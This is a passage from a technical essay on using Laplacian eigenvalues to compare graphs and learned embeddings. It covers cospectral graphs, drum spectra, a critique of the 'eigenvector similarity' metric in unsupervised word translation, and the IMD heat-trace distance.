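with heavier edges counting for more in the average. The number of neighbours does not appear. In the star, take any pattern that is 0 at the centre and adds up to 0 over the three arms. Every item's neighbours then average 0, so λ is 1, and there are two independent patterns of this kind. The pattern that is +1 at the centre and −1 on the arms gives λ = 2.

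The same reasoning applies to every graph that splits into two groups of p and q items, with each item joined to every item in the other group and to none in its own. Butler and Grout (2010) point out in *A construction of cospectral graphs for the normalized Laplacian* that the eigenvalues of such a graph are 0, 1 (repeated p + q − 2 times) and 2. With 1,000 items, two groups of 500 have 250,000 edges between them and a star has 999, yet the two graphs have the same normalised spectrum.

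Butler and Grout also construct examples that don't split into two groups in this way. In one, eight items all have edges to each other, and each also has an edge to exactly one of three outlying items. The spectrum is the same whether the outliers have 6, 1 and 1 of these edges or 3, 3 and 2. Another construction gives 2^⌊n/7⌋ non-isomorphic graphs on n items that all have the same spectrum. For 1,000 items, that is more than 10^42 graphs.

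Using several matrices does not always help to tell graphs apart. If every item has the same degree, two graphs whose spectra match for one of the standard matrices have matching spectra for all of them. Sason and colleagues show two such graphs, each with ten items of degree 4. Both have 20 edges and 8 triangles, but only one has edges that belong to three triangles each, and it has two of them.

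### Drums and Shape-DNA

The same question arose for continuous shapes in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Drum?* (1966), where Mark Kac asked whether a drum's frequencies determine its outline. The frequencies are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues of the drum's Laplacian. In 1964, John Milnor had already found two 16-dimensional tori (glued from skewed boxes) that have the same eigenvalues but different shapes.

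In 1992, Carolyn Gordon, David Webb and Scott Wolpert answered the question for flat drums by finding two different eight-sided polygons with the same frequencies. Each polygon consists of seven copies of one triangle. To check that the frequencies agree, we can cut a vibration of the first drum into its seven triangular pieces and place suitable sums and differences of them on the triangles of the second, where they form a vibration with the same frequency. Like the matrix Q, this method combines pieces instead of just rearranging them.

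Some shapes can be identified by their spectra. Kac showed that a drum's frequencies determine its area and perimeter. A disc has the largest area for its perimeter, so any drum with the spectrum of a disc is a disc. Hamid Hezari and Steve Zelditch later proved that if an ellipse is close enough to a circle, no differently shaped drum with a smooth boundary has the same spectrum.

Martin Reuter, Franz-Erich Wolter and Niklas Peinecke applied this in 2006 with Shape-DNA, which identifies surfaces and solids by the smallest eigenvalues of their Laplace–Beltrami operators. Bending a surface without stretching it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so a figure keeps nearly the same spectrum when it changes pose. The known pairs of different shapes with equal spectra are specially constructed, and Reuter and colleagues did not expect them to cause problems in practice.

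This success is evidence that low eigenvalues carry a lot of information about shape. But Shape-DNA works on two- or three-dimensional objects, whose surfaces a fine mesh can describe accurately, whereas 1,000 embeddings are a very coarse sample of a high-dimensional cloud. Recognising a shape also does not require knowing which point is which.

### How rare exact coincidences are

Butler and Grout counted the small graphs that share a spectrum with a non-isomorphic graph. They took the counts for the adjacency matrix (1 for each edge and 0 elsewhere) and the unnormalised Laplacian from earlier work.

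| Items | Graphs | Mate for normalised Laplacian | Mate for unnormalised Laplacian | Mate for adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 156 | 14 (9.0%) | 4 (2.6%) | 10 (6.4%) |
| 7 | 1,044 | 52 (5.0%) | 130 (12.5%) | 110 (10.5%) |
| 8 | 12,346 | 201 (1.6%) | 1,767 (14.3%) | 1,722 (13.9%) |
| 9 | 274,668 | 1,092 (0.4%) | 42,595 (15.5%) | 51,039 (18.6%) |

The share of graphs that have the same spectrum as another graph falls quickly with graph size for the normalised Laplacian, but is still rising at nine items for the other two matrices. At 12 items, about 80 percent of graphs are determined by their adjacency spectrum, according to *Contributions in Algebraic Graph Theory* (2026).

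Edwin van Dam and Willem Haemers suggested in 2003 that almost all graphs are determined by their adjacency spectrum, meaning that the share of graphs with the same spectrum as a structurally different graph tends to 0 as graphs grow. This is now called Haemers' conjecture and remains open, as Weisstein notes in *Haemers Conjecture*. Koval and Kwan (2024), in *Exponentially many graphs are determined by their spectrum*, proved that the number of graphs determined by their spectrum grows at least exponentially with the number of items n. This lower bound is still a vanishing fraction of all graphs, whose number grows like an exponential of n², as *On the satisfaction frequency of spectral characterization conditions* (2026) points out.

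Xiang (2026) proved a closely related version in October 2026, in *Almost all graphs are determined by their generalized spectrum*. This version uses the eigenvalues of two adjacency matrices, the graph's own and that of its complement, which has an edge exactly where the graph has none. If a coin flip decides each edge, the probability that the two lists of eigenvalues determine the graph tends to 1 as the graph grows. Xiang wrote the paper with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, and there is a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

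If two graphs have the same pair of lists, an orthogonal matrix Q whose rows each add up to 1 turns one adjacency matrix into the other. For almost every graph, the entries of Q must be rational, and Q is a permutation matrix exactly when their common denominator is 1. The 4 × 4 matrix with −1/2 on the diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else is an example with denominator 2. Xiang shows that, with probability tending to 1, no prime divides the common denominator, so the denominator is 1 and Q is a permutation matrix.

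A coin-flip graph is much denser than a k-NN graph. With 1,000 items, it joins each item to about 500 others, while a k-NN graph with k = 15 joins each to at most 30 on average. Results for sparse graphs are less favourable. Allen Schwenk proved in 1973 that almost all trees (connected graphs without cycles) have a mate for the adjacency matrix. In *Are sparse graphs typically determined by their spectrum?*, Van de Berg and Van Werde (2026) studied random graphs with a fixed average degree above 1. According to Xiang, they found that the largest connected piece typically has a mate, but that standard local changes typically don't produce one for the part left after removing its dangling trees. A k-NN graph with k = 15 has no dangling trees, because every item has at least 15 neighbours, so the unfavourable results for sparse graphs may not apply to it either.

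### Weighted graphs

All these results are about graphs whose edges are either present or absent. When edges have weights, exact coincidences are easy to construct. Take the ring with strong edges of weight 1, and let its two weak edges have weights b and c instead of both having weight 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 1 − s, 1 + s and 2, where

s = (1 − bc) / ((1 + b)(1 + c)).

With b = c = 0.1, s is 9/11, which gives the earlier eigenvalues of 0.18 and 1.82. But s is also 9/11 for b = 0.15 and c = 0.054, and for every other pair of weights with 9(b + c) + 20bc = 2. At one end of this family, c is 0 and b is 2/9, so the ring becomes a chain with a single weak link but keeps the same spectrum.

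Larger graphs can vary in even more ways without changing their spectrum. With 1,000 items and k = 15, a k-NN graph has at least 7,500 weights, while its spectrum has only 1,000 numbers. Typical weights can therefore change in thousands of independent directions while every eigenvalue stays fixed. We can't tell from this count alone how different the graphs in such a family can be. But it does mean that the spectrum of a weighted graph would not identify it uniquely even if Haemers' conjecture were proved.

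### Near matches among 50 eigenvalues

Even if every graph had a unique spectrum, two very different graphs could still have very similar spectra. A uniqueness theorem applies only when all the eigenvalues agree exactly, but in published comparisons researchers use perhaps 50 eigenvalues from each graph and check whether the distance between the two sets is small.

Many different graphs can have the same 50 eigenvalues after rounding. By a standard asymptotic formula, there are more than 10^13,000 graphs in which each of 1,000 items has exactly 15 neighbours, even if relabelled copies count as one graph. Dividing the 50 eigenvalues by the largest of them leaves 49 free numbers between 0 and 1. Rounded to three decimal places, these can form fewer than 10^148 different lists, so on average more than 10^12,000 graphs share each list. Their exact spectra could all be different, but the differences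 would be too small to see at this precision.

Two random 15-neighbour graphs drawn independently share about 1.5 percent of their edges, as expected by chance. Yet their lowest 50 non-zero eigenvalues are nearly the same, because large random graphs of this kind all have nearly the same spectrum. A significance test has to allow for this similarity between unrelated graphs.

### What a large distance rules out

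A difference in spectra is more conclusive than a match. Najem and Mouawad (2026) note in *Finding graph isomorphisms in heated spaces in almost no time* that a spectral mismatch proves two graphs are not isomorphic. That is of little use on its own, since nobody expects two neural networks to have exactly isomorphic graphs. It would be more useful to know how far from isomorphic the graphs must be, given the difference in their spectra.

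The Hoffman–Wielandt inequality of 1953 gives an answer. Let λᵢ and μᵢ be the sorted eigenvalues of two Laplacians L and M, and write ‖L − M‖² for the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Then

Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)² ≤ ‖L − PMPᵀ‖² for every relabelling P.

To see why, let uᵢ and vⱼ be the unit-length eigenvectors of L and M. Expanding the square gives

‖L − M‖² = Σ λᵢ² + Σ μⱼ² − 2 Σ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)².

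The squared dot products form a table whose rows and columns each add up to 1, so the last sum is largest when each eigenvector of L matches the eigenvector of M at the same place in the list. The right-hand side then reduces to Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)². The spectral distance is therefore the difference that would remain if the eigenvectors matched. Relabelling M changes its eigenvectors but not its eigenvalues, so the bound holds for every P.

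For the two models of the four items, the left-hand side is 0. With the items correctly labelled, the right-hand side is 6.6, because four strong links are each present in only one of the models. If we swap "dog" and "car" in one model, the right-hand side also falls to 0. A large spectral distance therefore rules out a close match under any pairing of the items, but a small distance does not establish a match under a particular pairing, and there may be no good pairing at all.

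Even a seemingly large difference between spectra may guarantee only a small difference between the graphs. Suppose that two unweighted graphs each have 1,000 items with exactly 15 neighbours per item, and that each of their 50 lowest non-zero eigenvalues differs by 0.1. The left-hand side is then at least 0.5. Each edge that is present in only one graph adds 2/15² to the right-hand side, so the graphs must differ in at least 57 edges under every pairing. Graphs with no edges in common would differ in 15,000, so the bound still allows nearly all the items' neighbours to be the same in both models.

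After dividing by the largest retained eigenvalue, the inequality applies to the rescaled matrices L/λₘ and M/μₘ, not to the Laplacians themselves. If the retained eigenvalues are all around 0.01, a change of 0.002 in one of them becomes about 0.2 after division. Two nearly identical graphs can therefore have a large δ, so it helps to check the undivided eigenvalues before concluding that two models differ.

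If both models were given the same items, we already know the correct pairing, so we can compute ‖L − M‖² directly instead of using the eigenvalues to bound it.

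## Word embeddings in different languages, 2018–2023

Translation researchers were the first to make sustained use of Laplacian eigenvalues to compare learned embeddings. A word embedding model learns a vector for each word in a language from the contexts the word appears in. English and Spanish vectors trained separately have unrelated coordinates, but "dog" should be near "cat" in the English set and "perro" near "gato" in the Spanish set. If the two sets have nearly the same shape, some rotation will roughly align them, and the Spanish word whose vector is closest to a rotated English vector should be the translation of that English word. This method would need no dictionary, which would help most with languages that have few translated texts.

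### The isomorphism assumption

In 2018, Alexis Conneau and colleagues published a method of this kind that worked well for several language pairs. It has four steps.

1. Train word vectors for each language separately.
2. Find a first mapping by adversarial training. One network learns to tell mapped English vectors from Spanish ones, while the mapping changes to make this harder.
3. Use the mapping to build a small dictionary of frequent words, keeping only pairs that are each other's best match. Compute the rotation that fits these pairs best, and repeat with the new rotation.
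4. Translate each word by finding the nearest vector in the other language, with a correction for vectors that are close to a great many others.

Step 2 can succeed only if the shapes of the clouds are enough to identify the right mapping. The method therefore assumes that the two languages' neighbour graphs are approximately isomorphic, meaning that they would be isomorphic if a few words were removed. The usual argument is that people use different languages to say similar things in similar contexts. If one cloud were an exact rotation of the other, the graphs would be isomorphic, but graphs can also be isomorphic when no such rotation exists.

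Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the assumption that word embeddings in different languages have isomorphic nearest-neighbour graphs. They built graphs for the ten most frequent English words and for their German translations, and the two were not isomorphic. The same was true for the ten most frequent nouns. They then compared ten random samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations, and the graphs were isomorphic for only one sample.

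They took this as evidence that the embeddings are not even approximately isomorphic, but an exact test can't show that. Moving a single edge usually makes two isomorphic graphs non-isomorphic, so nearly isomorphic graphs fail the test just as unrelated ones do. They needed a graded score to measure how much the graphs differ, so they used Laplacian eigenvalues.

### Eigenvector similarity

The metric uses the unnormalised Laplacians of graphs with unweighted edges. For each graph, sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 90 percent of their total. Let k be the smaller of the two counts. The score is then

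Δ = Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues of each graph. Søgaard and colleagues called it "eigenvector similarity", and the name has stuck, although Δ uses no eigenvectors and is a distance, with higher values for less similar graphs.

For example, the equal-weight ring with four items has the unnormalised eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the star with four items has 4, 1, 1 and 0. In both graphs, it takes three eigenvalues to reach 90 percent of the total, so Δ = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The cut-off matters in graphs this small. The text of the 2018 paper describes a sum below 90 percent, but the formula uses a sum above it. If we stop before reaching 90 percent, k is 2 and Δ is 1.

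The metric compares the largest eigenvalues, which reflect the graph's fine structure, whereas Sarkar and most others compare the smallest, which reflect its coarse structure. For the weighted ring of cat, dog, car and bus, the unnormalised eigenvalues are 2.2, 2, 0.2 and 0. The first two already make up 95 percent of the total, so the metric drops 0.2, the eigenvalue for the division between animals and vehicles.

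The largest eigenvalues also depend heavily on hubs, which are items that many others have as a near neighbour. If an item has d neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the unnormalised Laplacian is at least d + 1. This eigenvalue is the greatest roughness of any pattern f, where roughness is Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σ fᵢ² and the first sum runs over edges. Suppose a pattern has the value d on the hub, −1 on each of its neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Each of the hub's d edges adds (d + 1)² to the numerator, other edges cannot reduce it, and the denominator is d² + d. The roughness is therefore at least d(d + 1)² / (d² + d) = d + 1. In the star, the hub has three neighbours and the largest eigenvalue is exactly 4.

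Squaring the differences strengthens the effect. If the biggest hubs in two graphs have 100 and 130 neighbours, and the largest eigenvalues are close to 101 and 131, this one pair of eigenvalues adds about 900 to Δ, however similar the graphs are otherwise. Normalised eigenvalues never exceed 2, so a single hub can't dominate a comparison in this way.

### Eight language pairs

Søgaard and colleagues ran Conneau's method on eight language pairs, using 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia. They measured precision, the percentage of test words whose nearest vector in the other language is a correct translation. They also tried a version that skips the adversarial step and starts from words spelled the same in both languages.

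| Language pair | Δ | Precision, no dictionary | Precision, starting from identical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.62 | 24.35 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.00 | 31.45 |
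| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.09 | 28.01 |

The correlation between Δ and precision without a dictionary is −0.89, which the paper gives as 0.89. This correlation is strong but based on eight language pairs. A standard 95 percent interval would run from about −0.49 to −0.98 if the pairs were independent, but they are not, since seven of them include English.

The values of Δ come from very small graphs. For each language pair, Søgaard and colleagues sampled ten sets of ten words and compared each set's graph with the graph of its translations, which they took from the benchmark dictionaries. Computing Δ doesn't require knowing which word translates which, but choosing the words this way requires a dictionary, which the method was meant to avoid. They also didn't report Δ for sets that aren't translations of each other, so we can't tell how much of the similarity depends on the words being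 translations.

The shape of the clouds only partly explains the near-zero precisions. With other random seeds, English paired with Estonian, Finnish or Greek did about as well as English–Turkish in roughly one run in ten, even though the vectors, and therefore Δ, were the same in every run. Starting from identical words raised English–Greek precision from 0.07 to 42.96 percent. With that starting point, the correlation between Δ and precision across the eight pairs weakens to −0.69, so part of what Δ predicted in 2018 was how often the adversarial step got stuck.

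Other changes caused failures as complete as the one for Finnish. When the English vectors were trained with skip-gram, which predicts the context from a word, and the Spanish vectors with CBOW, which predicts a word from its context, English–Spanish precision fell from 81.89 percent to 0. Precision was also close to zero when the English and Spanish texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary proceedings and medical documents. The published values of Δ cover only the eight pairs in the table, so they don't show whether Δ would have predicted these failures.

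### Hundreds of language pairs

In *The Secret is in the Spectra*, Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020) tested Δ on far more data. They covered 556 language pairs for dictionary induction, and also tested machine translation into English, parsing (analysing sentence structure) and part-of-speech tagging. They computed Δ from the 10,000 most frequent words in each language, without using any translations.

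They compared it with measures based on the singular values of the centred embedding matrix, whose squares are proportional to the covariance eigenvalues. One is the singular value gap, the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the two languages' singular values. Another is the harmonic mean of the two languages' effective condition numbers. A language's effective condition number is its largest singular value divided by the smallest one that still carries significant information. The table gives the absolute value of each measure's correlation with performance. The correlations are negative because all three measures are higher for harder pairs. For dictionary induction, the ranges cover three translation methods, scored by how high they rank the correct translation.

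| Task | Language pairs | Laplacian eigenvalues (Δ) | Singular value gap | Effective condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary induction, PanLex | 420 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Dictionary induction, MUSE | 108 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Dictionary induction, Google Translate | 28 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Machine translation | 54 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
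| Parsing | 930 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 840 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Δ correlated much more weakly with dictionary induction performance than the 0.89 that Søgaard and colleagues reported when they introduced it for that task. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25 percent of the variance, while 0.79 accounts for 62 percent. The comparison is slightly biased towards the singular value gap, because Dubossarsky and colleagues used only the first 40 singular values for dictionary induction after finding that this worked a little better. But the gap also beat Δ when it was computed from all the singular values.

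Dubossarsky and colleagues attribute the difference to the neighbour graph, which discards information about how all the vectors relate to one another. But their results suggest a more basic problem with judging similarity measures by what they predict. A measure can predict translation quality well by capturing how good the two sets of vectors are, without measuring whether they have the same shape. The harmonic mean of two condition numbers, for example, doesn't compare the two languages. Two identical copies of a badly conditioned set of vectors get a high score, and two well-conditioned sets get a low one even if their shapes differ. Yet this measure had the strongest correlation of the three for two of the three translation methods on PanLex, the largest dictionary set.

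### Japanese, Chinese and hubs

The prediction also depends on the translation method. Marchisio, Saad-Eldin and colleagues (2022), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low-Resource Languages using Graph Matching via Optimal Transport*, measured Δ between English and 16 other languages. Δ ranged from 9.91 for Spanish to 894.20 for Japanese. They then translated between English and each language with two methods, giving each method 200 known word pairs to start from.

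The first method, Procrustes, finds the rotation that best fits the known pairs. Its precision had almost no correlation with Δ for translation into English (−0.06) and a weak one for translation out of English (−0.28). The second method, GOAT, finds the relabelling that best matches the two languages' tables of word similarities. The corresponding correlations were −0.67 and −0.75. The quantity GOAT minimises has the same form as the right-hand side of the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, with similarity tables in place of Laplacians, so a link with eigenvalues is plausible.

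However, the correlation of −0.75 depends mostly on Japanese and Chinese, which have by far the largest distances (894.20 and 519.82) and the lowest precision. For the other 14 languages, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only −0.25. Macedonian, for example, is four times as far from English as Bengali is (151.02 against 37.79), but GOAT translated 57.6 percent of the test words into Macedonian correctly and only 35.4 percent into Bengali.

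The distances for Japanese and Chinese may partly reflect a defect in the vectors. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, examined pretrained vectors from the same source. A single direction accounted for 96.71 percent of the variance in the Japanese vectors and 49.17 percent in the Chinese ones, compared with 4 to 11 percent in seven other languages. The average cosine similarity between two Japanese words was 0.991, so nearly all the vectors pointed in almost the same direction. Li and colleagues expected this to produce hubs, which also raise the largest Laplacian eigenvalues. Their system's precision for English to Japanese rose from 0 to 48.87 percent when they removed the dominant direction. If that direction also inflates Δ, part of the large distance for Japanese comes from this set of vectors rather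 than from the language.

### Undertrained embeddings

Søgaard and colleagues had linked the failures mainly to differences between languages, such as Finnish's many case endings. Two years later, the same three researchers considered another explanation in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020). Languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so their vectors may simply be poor.

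To separate the two explanations, they trained word vectors for Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, which have large Wikipedias, on samples ranging from 10,000 to 15 million sentences. They aligned each set with fully trained English vectors, using a starting dictionary. Both the translations and the measures of isomorphism, including Δ for Spanish, improved with more text. Training for longer had a similar effect.

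They also aligned English with itself, which rules out any difference between languages, using one set of vectors from the full Wikipedia and another from a sample. The alignment matched every frequent word correctly only when the sample had at least a million sentences, and every infrequent word only with five million. The Wikipedias of most smaller languages contain less text than this.

Spanish and Basque provided a more realistic test. With full Wikipedias, translation from English had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.757 for Spanish and 0.466 for Basque, a gap of 0.291. (A score of 1 means the correct translation always comes first.) Using equally large samples on similar topics reduced the gap to 0.243, and also removing word endings reduced it to 0.129. But removing the endings lowered both scores, and the gap narrowed because Spanish fell more, from 0.663 to 0.533, than Basque, from 0.420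 to 0.404. This fits the idea that differences in word endings complicate the comparison, but it doesn't show that Basque vectors would align as well as Spanish ones if they were trained on more text.

Finnish is a possible counterexample. In 2018, Søgaard and colleagues retrained the Finnish vectors on 1.7 billion words from the web, and precision was still 0. But that test changed the type of text as well as the amount, and they also found that a mismatch in domain was enough to make even English–Spanish fail. Together, the experiments show that the amount of training strongly affects how similar two clouds are, but they don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the languages.

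Vulić and colleagues also warned that isomorphism scores for different language pairs are not directly comparable, although the 2018 correlation had relied on comparing them. They instead tracked changes within each pair.

### Lowering the distance during training

If a small Δ makes two languages easier to align, training the vectors to have a smaller Δ should improve translation. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil vectors with an extra loss term that favours similarity to fixed English vectors. They tried seven versions of the term, one of them based on Δ. Gradient-based training can't use a nearest-neighbour graph, because the choice of neighbours changes in jumps, so this version connects every pair of the 2,000 most frequent words with a weighted edge.

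The training reduced Δ by 38 percent for Bengali, 23 percent for Ukrainian and 47 percent for Tamil. Precision rose only slightly, from 13.2 to 13.4 percent for Bengali, from 12.6 to 13.4 percent for Ukrainian and from 3.2 to 5.2 percent for Tamil. The Bengali and Tamil gains are smaller than the variation between runs, which for Tamil had a standard deviation of over 4 points.

Five of the other versions use known translations, and with these Δ and precision often did not move in the expected directions. For Tamil, one version lowered Δ from 74.7 to 37.7, but precision also fell, from 11.6 to 10.7 percent. For Ukrainian, all five versions increased both Δ and precision. In *GRI*, Ali, Hu and colleagues (2023) used the same languages and text with a different method, which blends each word's vector with those of related words during training. The table gives the Ukrainian results from both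 studies, ordered by Δ.

| Study | Extra term in the loss | Δ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoVec | None | 49.9 | 14.4 |
| IsoVec | Correlation of word similarities | 60.4 | 15.9 |
| IsoVec | Correlation of word similarities, starting from English vectors | 65.6 | 17.1 |
| IsoVec | Distance between translations | 68.5 | 16.5 |
| IsoVec | Distance after rotation | 72.8 | 16.0 |
| IsoVec | Distance after rotation, starting from English vectors | 77.2 | 17.1 |
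| GRI | Distance after rotation, starting from English vectors | 10.92 | 21.37 |
| GRI | Distance after rotation | 29.53 | 27.97 |
| GRI | Distance between translations | 30.64 | 18.75 |

Marchisio and colleagues calculated the correlation between Δ and precision over 25 IsoVec runs for each language. If a lower Δ went with better translation, the correlations would be negative. They were 0.17 for Bengali, −0.05 for Ukrainian and 0.05 for Tamil. Pooling the three languages gave a fairly strong positive correlation of 0.57, because Tamil had both the lowest distances and the lowest precision.

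In the metric's defence, precision varied by only a point or two within each language, which may be too little for any measure to detect. Marchisio and colleagues suggested this themselves and called for a more sensitive metric. The GRI results have a wider spread but are mixed. In all three languages, the version with the highest Δ had the lowest precision, as expected, but the version with the lowest Δ never had the highest precision. With only three versions per language, this is weak evidence either way. Ali and colleagues concluded that neither Δ nor the other metric they tried, a correlation of word similarities, truly tracks precision.

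Δ can also fall because the vectors have lost information. Li and colleagues cut 300-dimensional vectors down to fewer dimensions and found that Δ between English and four distant languages dropped sharply. In the extreme case of one dimension, all the words lie along a line, so every neighbour graph is roughly a set of chains, whatever the language. Starting with fewer dimensions was useful, since English to Thai failed when the system began with all 300. But the lower-dimensional vectors gave poor translations. Precision for English to Thai was 0.40 percent at 50 dimensions and reached 21.60 percent only after the system had gradually returned to 300.

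### Predicting a task across language pairs

Language pairs differ in many ways at once, including the amount of text, its topics, the grammar of the languages and the number of hubs in the vectors. Any measure that responds to one of these can correlate with translation quality across pairs. Such a correlation is useful for tasks such as choosing which language to transfer a parser from, whatever its cause, but it is poor evidence that similar eigenvalues cause good alignment. When Marchisio and colleagues lowered Δ directly while keeping the languages and the text the same, translation barely improved.

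The correlation also can't show that the eigenvalues measure whether meanings match. Shuffling the Spanish words at random among their vectors would only relabel the graph, so Δ would stay the same while precision dropped to almost nothing. Δ can predict precision only because, in embeddings from real training runs, words with the same meaning tend to be in corresponding places when two languages have similarly shaped clouds of vectors. Checking this for a particular pair of languages requires some known translations.

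## Two distances built on heat diffusion: IMD and LES

The metric for word translation used only the eigenvalues at one end of the spectrum. Two later distances use a model of heat spreading through a graph to determine how much each eigenvalue counts. Tsitsulin and colleagues proposed the Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance (IMD) in *The Shape of Data*, and Shnitzer and colleagues proposed the log-Euclidean signature (LES) distance in 2022.

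### Diffusion time as a scale

One unit of heat starts on a single item and flows along the edges, faster along the heavier ones. The heat on an item at time t equals the probability that a random walker from the same starting point is then on that item. The walker chooses edges by weight, as before, but moves at random moments, once per unit of time on average.

In the ring of cat, dog, car and bus with weak edges of weight 0.1, heat that starts on the cat spreads as follows.

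| Time t | Cat | Dog | Car and bus together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 | 53% | 38% | 8% |
| 10 | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

At t = 0.1, almost all the heat is still at the cat node. By t = 10, it has evened out between cat and dog, so only the division between animals and vehicles is still visible. By t = 100, the heat has evened out between animals and vehicles too.

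Diffusion for time t multiplies each eigenvector's pattern by exp(−tλ), where λ is its eigenvalue. A pattern with λ much larger than 1/t has almost vanished by then, and one with λ much smaller than 1/t has barely changed. The heat trace, Σ exp(−tλ), therefore roughly counts the eigenvalues below 1/t. We get the same total if we place one unit of heat on each item in turn, let it diffuse for time t, and add up the amounts left on the starting items. The trace is N, the number of items, at t = 0 and falls towards the number of disconnected pieces of the graph as t grows.

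The heat trace at all times contains the same information as the spectrum, so diffusion only adds a way of weighting the eigenvalues. Mémoli (2011), in *A spectral notion of Gromov–Wasserstein distance and related methods*, shows how to recover the eigenvalues from the heat trace. The term that decays most slowly gives the smallest eigenvalue and the number of times it occurs. Subtracting that term reveals the next one, and so on.

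Mémoli also cites a theorem that supports treating time as a scale. As time t grows, heat flow on a line stretched unevenly in a repeating pattern approaches the flow on an evenly stretched line, with an error of at most a constant divided by t. Small irregularities therefore have little effect at long times. The theorem covers only one dimension, and Mémoli writes that much work remains before "scale" has a precise meaning for general shapes.

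Tsitsulin and colleagues introduced NetLSD in 2018 to compare graphs. It records each graph's heat trace at a series of times and takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists of values. IMD applies the same idea to point clouds but combines the values across times differently.

### The spectral Gromov–Wasserstein distance

The rule in IMD comes from Mémoli's spectral Gromov–Wasserstein distance between two smooth shapes. The definition has four steps.

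1. Choose a matching between the points of the two shapes. One point may be shared out among several partners.
2. Take two points on the first shape and their partners on the second. Compare how much heat flows between the two points in time t on each shape.
3. Combine the disagreements over all such pairs, multiply by the weight exp(−2(t + 1/t)), and keep the time at which the result is largest.
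4. Do this for every possible matching and keep the smallest result.

The distance is 0 only if some matching preserves all distances measured along the surfaces. It depends on how the points are matched, but it doesn't require a matching as input. Searching all matchings is impractical for large sets, so Mémoli derives lower bounds that are easier to compute.

The simplest bound uses the heat trace. Suppose every weighted disagreement under the best matching is at most η. The two points in step 2 can be the same point, so the heat remaining at any point differs from the heat remaining at its partner by at most η divided by the weight. The averages over all the points then differ by at most the same amount, and in Mémoli's units these averages are the two heat traces. The weighted gap between the heat traces is therefore at most η at every time.

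Mémoli proves this for the version of the distance that takes the largest disagreement in step 3. Tsitsulin and colleagues state the bound for a version that takes the root-mean-square disagreement instead. This is never larger than the largest disagreement and can be smaller, so Mémoli's proof does not establish the bound for their version. The theorem also applies to smooth surfaces without edges, not to neighbour graphs built from samples. So IMD is easier to defend as a comparison of two heat traces than as a measured lower bound.

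### Computing IMD

For each set of embeddings, IMD joins every point to its five nearest neighbours, keeps an edge if either point lists the other, and gives every edge the weight 1. It then estimates the heat trace h(t) of the normalised Laplacian at times from 0.1 to 10. Computing all the eigenvalues would be slow for a large graph, so Tsitsulin and colleagues apply exp(−tL) approximately to 100 random vectors and average the results, with a reported error of about 10⁻³. The distance between two sets is

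IMD = max over t of exp(−2(t + 1/t)) · |h₁(t) − h₂(t)|.

The weight peaks at exp(−4), or 0.018, when t = 1. At t = 0.1 and t = 10 it is exp(−20.2), about a ten-millionth of the peak. The next table compares two rings of four items. The weak edges have weight 0.1 in one ring and 0.5 in the other.

| t | h(t), weak edges 0.1 | h(t), weak edges 0.5 | Gap | Weight | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
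| 0.1 | 3.634 | 3.629 | 0.005 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 | 2.131 | 1.912 | 0.219 | 0.018 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 1.586 | 1.156 | 0.430 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 1.162 | 1.001 | 0.161 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The heat traces differ most near t = 3, but the weighted gap is largest at about t = 1.25, where it is 0.0046. The two graphs still differ clearly at t = 10, but the weight there is so small that this difference has almost no effect on IMD.

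IMD is multi-scale in form, but it mostly measures how neighbourhoods a few steps wide are connected. Tsitsulin and colleagues describe its weight as favouring medium-scale differences, which is true within the range from t = 0.1 to t = 10. In a graph of 10,000 items, however, these are all short times, because a random walker has taken only one step on average by t = 1 and ten by t = 10. For example, if one eigenvalue is 0.01 in the first graph and 0.02 in the second, the broadest division is twice as sharp in the first, but the heat trace at t = 1 differs by only about 0.01 out of a total of about 4,000.

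The heat trace also varies little between graphs at these times. If 10,000 items form isolated groups of six, with every item joined to the other five in its group, the heat trace at t = 1 is 4,177. For a random graph of the same size with five neighbours per item, it is about 4,058, or 3 percent lower, even though the two graphs are about as different as graphs with five neighbours per item can be.

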